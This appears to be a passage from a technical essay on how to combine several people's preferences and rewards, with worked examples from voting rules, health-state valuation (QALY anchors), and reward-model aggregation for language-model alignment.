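Suppose the group uses range scaling and the list includes E, so that A wins. Ben can make B win by claiming that A is as bad for him as E. His value for A then falls from 0.5 to 0, which lowers A's total from 1.5 to 1, below B's 1.05. In general, a person who knows little about the others does best under range scaling by giving 1 to every option that is better than average and 0 to the rest. If everyone does this, the system becomes approval voting, in which people accept or reject each option.

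Variance scaling discourages this, because pushing values to the extremes increases their variance, and the rule then shrinks them. Under the formula for Ben's expected gain, the best values he can submit for a given variance are proportional to his true ones. Someone who can't predict what others want therefore does best by being honest. But if Ben knows Ana's values, he can still gain by lying. In the original example with four options, A beats B by 2.35 to 2.12. Ben can pretend that he cares only about B and not about C. His submitted standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.43, so his value for B rises from 2 to 2.31 after scaling, and B wins with 2.43. Armstrong notes that every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome rewards lying in some cases.

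People can exaggerate through demonstrations too, as in the multi-principal assistance games that Fickinger and colleagues study. One common algorithm pools the demonstrations and looks for a policy whose features match their average. Suppose Ana's demonstration has no roads along the river, and Ben would like 5 kilometres of them. If he demonstrates 5, the average is only 2.5, but he can get the 5 he wants by demonstrating 10.

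Their remedy is to learn from demonstrations that have consequences for the person giving them. If Ben has to drive the 10 kilometres himself, overstating his love of the river costs him something. We can write his aim as maximising

ρ × (reward from his own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot does),

where ρ is how much the demonstration matters to him compared with the robot's behaviour. If ρ is large enough, lying always costs more than it can gain. In a small simulated grid world, the person who had been misleading the robot became honest when ρ was above 100, and the total reward rose. Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that pranksters taught to make racist comments within a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences.

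Suppose three people each demonstrate one of three actions, and the robot takes the most popular one, breaking ties at random. Each person's values for the three actions add up to 1. Carla values them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people demonstrate her second and third favourites respectively. If she honestly demonstrates her favourite, the three actions tie and she gets 1/3 on average. If she demonstrates her second favourite instead, it wins and she gets 0.4. Switching benefits her whenever her second-highest value is above 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible lists of values.

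If ρ = 1, she also receives the reward of the action she demonstrates. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and switching is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she stays honest. Switching is now better only if twice her second-highest value exceeds her highest value plus 1/3, which is true for a ninth of the possible lists. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would still switch.

This is useful against strategic behaviour, but it doesn't help to compare people, because an honest demonstration shows which action is Carla's favourite, not how much she cares about it. Looking only at favourites can also miss a compromise like the ring road, which can have the highest total even though it is neither passenger's favourite.

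Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot carry out a person's chosen action only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People then choose actions in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking. With M actions, the highest possible total is at most of order √(M log M) times the total the robot achieves. This guarantee assumes total scaling, meaning that everyone's values add up to the same amount. If Ben's values could be a thousand times larger than Ana's, neither ranking would change, but a robot that followed Ana's could lose almost all of the total.

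## Calibrating by shared reference outcomes

Range, variance and total scaling derive each person's unit of reward from a list of options. A designer can instead choose particular outcomes, called anchors, and give each one the same value for everybody. One anchor fixes the offset of a person's rewards, and a second also fixes the scale.

In the shared car, the designer might set a cancelled trip to 0 for both Ana and Ben. We can still double all of Ben's values without moving that zero, so his scale remains free. If the designer also sets a free taxi that arrives on time to 1 for both, no freedom remains. Write x₀ and x₁ for the two anchors and fᵢ for person i's fitted reward, which equals βᵢrᵢ. The anchored value of a route y is

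(fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x₀)) / (fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₀)).

The precision βᵢ multiplies every term, so it cancels. Suppose Ben is twice as precise as Ana, the difference that earlier sent the car along the river road. Suppose also that, in a common unit, the cancelled trip is worth −1 to each of them and the taxi is worth 2. The anchored values of the motorway, the ring road and the river road are then 0.67, 0.53 and 0.33 for Ana, and 0.33, 0.53 and 0.67 for Ben. The ring road wins with a total of 1.07, against 1 for each of the others. Adding an option that is terrible for Ben halved his influence under range scaling, but it has no effect here.

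The method gives the right answer here because the gap between the anchors matters equally to both passengers. Suppose Ben enjoys driving, so the taxi is worth only 0.5 to him. His gap is then half as large as Ana's, but the designer still sets it to 1. This doubles all his other reward differences, so the car takes the river road, and the designer can't detect the mistake from Ben's choices.

### Death and full health

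Health services often compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, so five years in a state worth 0.6 count as 3. States that people consider worse than death have negative values.

Researchers can value health states with a choice experiment, in which people choose between two descriptions of poor health. The fitted values have an unknown scale and offset, so researchers rescale them with the formula above, taking death as x₀ and full health as x₁. This requires extra evidence about where death lies among the fitted values.

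Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, compared four sources of evidence about where death falls on a scale of health values: ratings, trade-offs between health and length of life, choices between lives of different lengths, and choices between poor health and immediate death. For the last source, they used fitted values from an earlier experiment, with full health at 0 and the worst health state at −9.306. On a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, a respondent who places death at −7.825 gives the worst state a value of (−9.306 + 7.825)/7.825 = −0.19, and one who places death at −4.717 gives it −0.97.

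People's answers also depended on the method. Three of the four methods show whether an individual thinks the worst state is better than death. Among the 299 respondents in the main sample, 53% gave the same answer under all three when thinking about their own health, and 36.5% did when imagining a ten-year-old child.

Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, show that the result can change a lot even when the choices stay the same. They analysed the choices of 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago. Each respondent chose between two impaired lives of equal length, then between one of those lives and either a shorter life in full health or immediate death. Zero can therefore be set at either immediate death or a life of no length. If zero is a life of no length and every year counts equally, someone who is indifferent between ten years in a health state and four years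 in full health values that state at 0.4. If later years count for less, at the 23% rate the study estimated, the same answer implies a value of about two thirds.

| Years | Outcome set to 0 | Value of the worst state | Gain from a year in full health instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count equally | Immediate death | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Count equally | Life of no length | −1.03 | 2.03 |
| Discounted | Immediate death | −0.21 | 1.21 |
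| Discounted | Life of no length | −0.54 | 1.54 |

Suppose a health service can either cure one patient of the worst state for a year or give another patient, who would otherwise die, an extra year in full health. The extra year gains 1 by definition, so it is the better use of money in the first row and the worse use in the other three.

The rows differ so much because respondents disliked immediate death more than the QALY model allows. Immediate death had a value of −2.1 when a life of no length was set to 0 and every year counted equally. Setting immediate death to 0 instead makes the gap between the anchors 3.1 times as wide, which pushes every health state towards 1. With discounting, the value of immediate death was only −0.28, so the choice of anchor mattered less.

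Pullenayegum and colleagues recommend the last row, whose value came closest to the −0.61 from separate interviews about trade-offs between health and length of life. This agreement supports their average values, but different people took part in the interviews, so it cannot show whether the anchors are right for any individual. *Valuing EQ-5D-Y*, a review of research on a health questionnaire for children, reports that the best way to anchor choice experiments remains unclear.

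### One rescaling or many

Anchoring puts people on a common scale only if researchers rescale each person separately, but they often rescale just the average. In *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a choice model to 1,001 people and asked a second group, of 203, to trade health against length of life in ten health states. They regressed the second group's values on the first group's and multiplied all the average weights by the resulting factor, about 0.105. This factor predicted the ten values better than one set by matching the worst state alone. But the average weights came from choices, so people who chose more precisely had already influenced them more, and multiplying the average by a single factor doesn't remove that extra influence.

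In *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) put each person's values on a scale with death at 0 and full health at 1 before averaging them. Respondents said whether they preferred death or the worst health state, then rated the one they preferred on a scale where the other was 0 and full health was 100. If someone prefers death and rates it d, the worst state has a value of −d/(100 − d). This is −1 for a rating of 50, −9 for 90 and −99 for 99, so one person who rates death at 99 lowers the average of 60 people by 1.65. The researchers excluded one respondent who rated death as equal to full health, which would have required dividing by zero. Among the other 60, the worst state averaged −1.6. When the researchers raised all values below −1 to −1, the average rose to 0.05.

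Individual anchors can also be unstable. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, 83% of respondents made the same choice between death and the worst state on two occasions. But their anchoring factors, which set the scale, agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.12 where 1 means perfect agreement. The average factor changed little, from −0.09 to −0.14. In *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*, Webb, O’Dwyer and colleagues (2020) anchored choices with participants' own ratings of death. They calculated each respondent's influence and checked how the results changed without unusually influential people.

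### When the gap matters more to some people

Most of Moolla and colleagues' respondents fell into two groups. One group valued a sample of health states between 0.5 and 1, and the other valued them between −1 and 0.5. Curing an illness therefore gains at most 0.5 for someone in the first group but up to 2 for someone in the second. People in the first group may mind illness less, or they may have more to lose by dying, and the anchored values would look the same in either case.

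Suppose that, in a common unit, severe pain is a loss of 30 for both Ana and Ben, but death would be a loss of 100 for Ana and 50 for Ben, perhaps because she has young children. After anchoring, the loss from pain is 0.3 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben. Ana's strong wish to stay alive therefore gives her half as much influence as Ben on whether the health service treats pain. In the extreme case, people refuse to choose death under any circumstances. Their choices are consistent with death being infinitely bad, which would put every living state at 1 and give them no influence on priorities between illnesses. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) warn in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* that the usual assumptions about choices between living states and death fail for at least some people, so the zero is probably in the wrong place.

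One defence of these anchors is that a year of healthy life should count equally, whoever lives it. That is a reasonable rule for a public health service, which should not give someone's life less weight because that person values it less. But the rule concerns the gap between death and full health, so it gives no reason to count Ben's pain twice as much as Ana's.

### One anchor in a reward model

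Reward models usually have at most one anchor. For example, the theory in *The Sign Estimator* includes an outside option that every user values at 0. We can think of it as receiving no answer. This anchor fixes only each user's offset. The scale still comes from the assumption that everyone chooses equally noisily, with β = 1.

A second anchor would remove the need for equal noise. In the paper's two-type example, the disputed answer has a fitted reward of +1 for the 70% majority and −10 for the minority. Suppose the developer adds a reference answer and sets it to 1 for everyone, and that its fitted reward was 1 for the majority and g for the minority. The anchored average is then

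0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10/g).

This is −2.3 if g = 1 and +0.4 if g = 10. It changes sign when g is about 4.3, the same threshold as when the minority chose more precisely. The developer no longer has to assume that both groups are equally noisy, but now has to assume that both care equally about receiving the reference answer instead of nothing.

### The log-sigmoid-centred transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a reference answer for another purpose. They want a chatbot to produce the answers that its reference version would give, on condition that the answers are good. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an answer is then proportional to π₀(y | x) × P(good | x, y). They add a control for the strength of the condition, which gives the target

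π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × P(good | x, y)^(1/κ).

Training on a reward u with a penalty of weight κ produces π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(u(x, y)/κ). The two expressions match if u = log P(good | x, y). Wang and colleagues call an answer good if a labeller would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. Therefore

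u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Centring, which means subtracting r_ref from r, removes the unknown constant for each prompt because the constant appears in both. Without centring, the constant would affect training. For example, the egg answers A and B had rewards of 2 and 1, or −8 and −9 after a shift that changed no predictions. Taking log σ of these rewards directly gives a gap between A and B of 0.19 before the shift and 1.00 after it.

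The transformation reduces the benefit of improving an answer that is already good. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, and the original chatbot gives both equally often. With κ = 1, training on raw rewards makes the second answer ten times as likely as the first, while training on u makes it only 1.01 times as likely.

It also changes what happens when developers add rewards for several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the judgements of an answer's properties are independent, the chance that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate chances. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

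u₁ + u₂ + … = log P(good on property 1 and property 2 and …).

Adding transformed rewards therefore acts as a logical AND. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that does well on both properties with an answer that excels on one property and is mediocre on the other.

| Win rates against the references | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | 81% |
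| 45% and 99% | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | 45% |

With raw rewards, training leaves the ratio between the two answers' probabilities unchanged. With transformed rewards and κ = 1, it multiplies the ratio by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8, in favour of the balanced answer. Independence is a strong assumption, since a single error could make an answer both unhelpful and harmful, but the balanced answer is more likely to be good on both properties even without it. Whatever the dependence, the balanced answer is good on both at least 80% of the time, and the other answer at most 45%.

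To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on human comparisons, and then trained a small language model on both. An answer counted as a win if a larger evaluator, not used in this training, scored it above the original model's median on both properties. The sum of transformed rewards produced more wins than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards, however far training had moved the model. It also did better when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 answers instead of training the model, which leaves little opportunity to exploit errors in the rewards. They attribute that advantage mainly to the logical AND. With heavier training, the model trained on raw rewards got worse as it exploited such errors, and the difference grew. A win is itself defined as a logical AND, so the experiment shows that the method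 achieves balance, which a weighted sum doesn't aim for.

In a separate test on helpfulness, centring alone made no difference, as we would expect, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change the best policy. Applying log σ without centring did worse than using raw rewards.

The reference answer also determines how much each property counts. The slope of u with respect to r is σ(r_ref − r), the chance that the answer loses to the reference. When the answer is level with the reference, the slope is 0.5. If the developers lower that property's reference by 2, the slope falls to 0.12, so improving the property adds only about a quarter as much to u as before. Wang and colleagues therefore use the references instead of explicit weights.

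### Properties and people

Wang and colleagues combine reward models for different properties, one per property, and contrast this with combining different people's preferences. If we instead gave each person a reward model and a reference answer, and people chose independently, the sum of transformed rewards would be the logarithm of the chance that everyone prefers the answer to their reference. Maximising the sum would therefore maximise the chance of unanimous approval. The sum rises little when someone who already likes an answer likes it more, but it can fall without limit as someone's dislike grows.

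A shared reference answer has the same value for everyone, log 0.5 = −0.69, and everyone has the same upper limit, 0, for an answer that always beats the reference. More precise people approach that limit sooner, so it isn't a true second anchor. For example, if an answer is better than the reference by 0.5 in a common unit, someone with β = 1 picks it 62% of the time and someone with β = 10 picks it 99% of the time, which gives values of −0.47 and −0.01.

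In the two-type example, suppose the alternative is the reference and the disputed answer is really worth +1 to the majority and −1 to the minority, for an average of +0.4. If everyone has β = 1, the answer's average transformed reward is −0.61, which ranks it above the reference at −0.69. If the minority instead has β = 10, its fitted reward is −10, and the average falls to −3.22, which ranks the answer below the reference. The ranking changes even though nobody's true rewards do, so the comparison between people still depends on choice noise.

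### Constants that theories assume

Some theories of learning from several people assume the missing constants at the start. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, consider a chatbot that serves several parties, each a person or a group, and keep a record of which party made each comparison. Party m's reward is

Rₘ(x, y) = θₘ·φ(x, y) + C₀,

where φ is a list of known features of the answer, θₘ is the party's list of weights, and C₀ is the same for everyone. The length of θₘ is at most B and the length of φ is at most L, so θₘ·φ always lies between −BL and BL. Choosing C₀ greater than BL makes every reward positive. This matters because one of the objectives that Zhong and colleagues study, Nash welfare, is the geometric mean of the parties' expected rewards, which ranks policies in the same way as their product.

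C₀ cancels from every comparison, so no amount of data can be used to estimate it. Zhong and colleagues state that different values of C₀ "may induce different welfare-maximizing policies" and that their guarantees apply only to the chosen value. Suppose BL = 1 and a chatbot can give Ana and Ben either a long answer or a short one.

| Answer | θ·φ for Ana and Ben | Sum without C₀ | Product, C₀ = 1.1 | Product, C₀ = 2 |
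|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.9, −0.3 | **0.6** | 1.60 | **4.93** |
| Short | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | **1.69** | 4.84 |

A common constant adds 2C₀ to both sums, so the long answer always has the higher one. It also adds the same amount to the lower of the two rewards, so the egalitarian choice is always the short answer. The product behaves differently. If a and b are the two people's values of θ·φ, then

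(a + C₀)(b + C₀) = ab + C₀(a + b) + C₀².

The last term is the same for both answers, and the middle term gives the sum more weight as C₀ grows. Here the choice switches from the short answer to the long one when C₀ passes 1.55.

The choice by product normally doesn't depend on scales, but with C₀ it does. If Ben's fitted weights double because he is twice as precise, C₀ doesn't change. With C₀ = 2, the products become 2.9 × 1.4 = 4.06 for the long answer and 2.2 × 2.4 = 5.28 for the short one, so the short answer is now chosen.

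The bound B doesn't calibrate the parties either, because it limits the length of each party's weight vector without making the lengths equal. If someone's choices are so consistent that larger weights always fit better, the fitted vector has length B, so B determines how much influence that person has.

Zhong and colleagues solve a different problem, learning many parties' rewards from limited data. They assume that each party's weights combine a few common patterns, so each party's comparisons help estimate the patterns for everyone. In a simulation with 24 parties, this method lost less Nash welfare than fitting each party separately or pooling their data. More data of this kind would improve the estimates of θₘ but would not reduce the uncertainty about C₀.

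Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, make similar assumptions without C₀. Everyone's rewards lie between the same two limits, and the same function turns reward gaps into choice probabilities for everyone. Each reward is a weighted sum of learned features with no separate constant, so an answer whose features are all zero is worth 0 to everybody. They combine rewards with the formula

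(1/α) × log(average of exp(αrᵢ)).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and for very negative α it approaches the lowest reward. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't change the ranking of answers, but changing everyone's unit can. With α = −1, the long answer scores 0.13 and the short one 0.20. If Ana and Ben were both half as precise, their fitted rewards would halve, and the long answer would score higher, at 0.106 compared with 0.100.

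Adding a constant to one person's rewards also matters, unless α = 0. Adding 2 to Ben's rewards for both answers raises the scores to 1.22 for the long answer and 0.77 for the short one. Park and colleagues subtract the expected reward of a reference set of answers, but for a group, they subtract it after combining the rewards, which doesn't remove Ben's constant.

They also relate this formula to a method that asks people for probabilities over answers and combines them directly. Their theorem says that the two methods agree if people choose by the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model and share a lower bound on their rewards. When α is not 0, the calculation also requires a further condition, such as the sum of exp(rᵢ) over the answers being the same for everyone. Suppose two answers are worth 0 and 1 to Ana and 3 and 0 to Ben, so both have a lowest reward of 0. With α = 1, combining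 the probabilities gives the first answer a 61% chance, while combining the rewards gives it 85%.

A developer could replace such assumed constants with measured anchors by including the same two reference answers in everyone's comparisons. The references should not be too far apart in quality. If the fitted gap between them is 7, the worse one wins only about once in 1,100 comparisons, so comparing them directly would reveal little about the size of the gap. Comparing each reference with answers of intermediate quality would measure the gap in smaller steps, as long as the Bradley–Terry model holds across all the answers.
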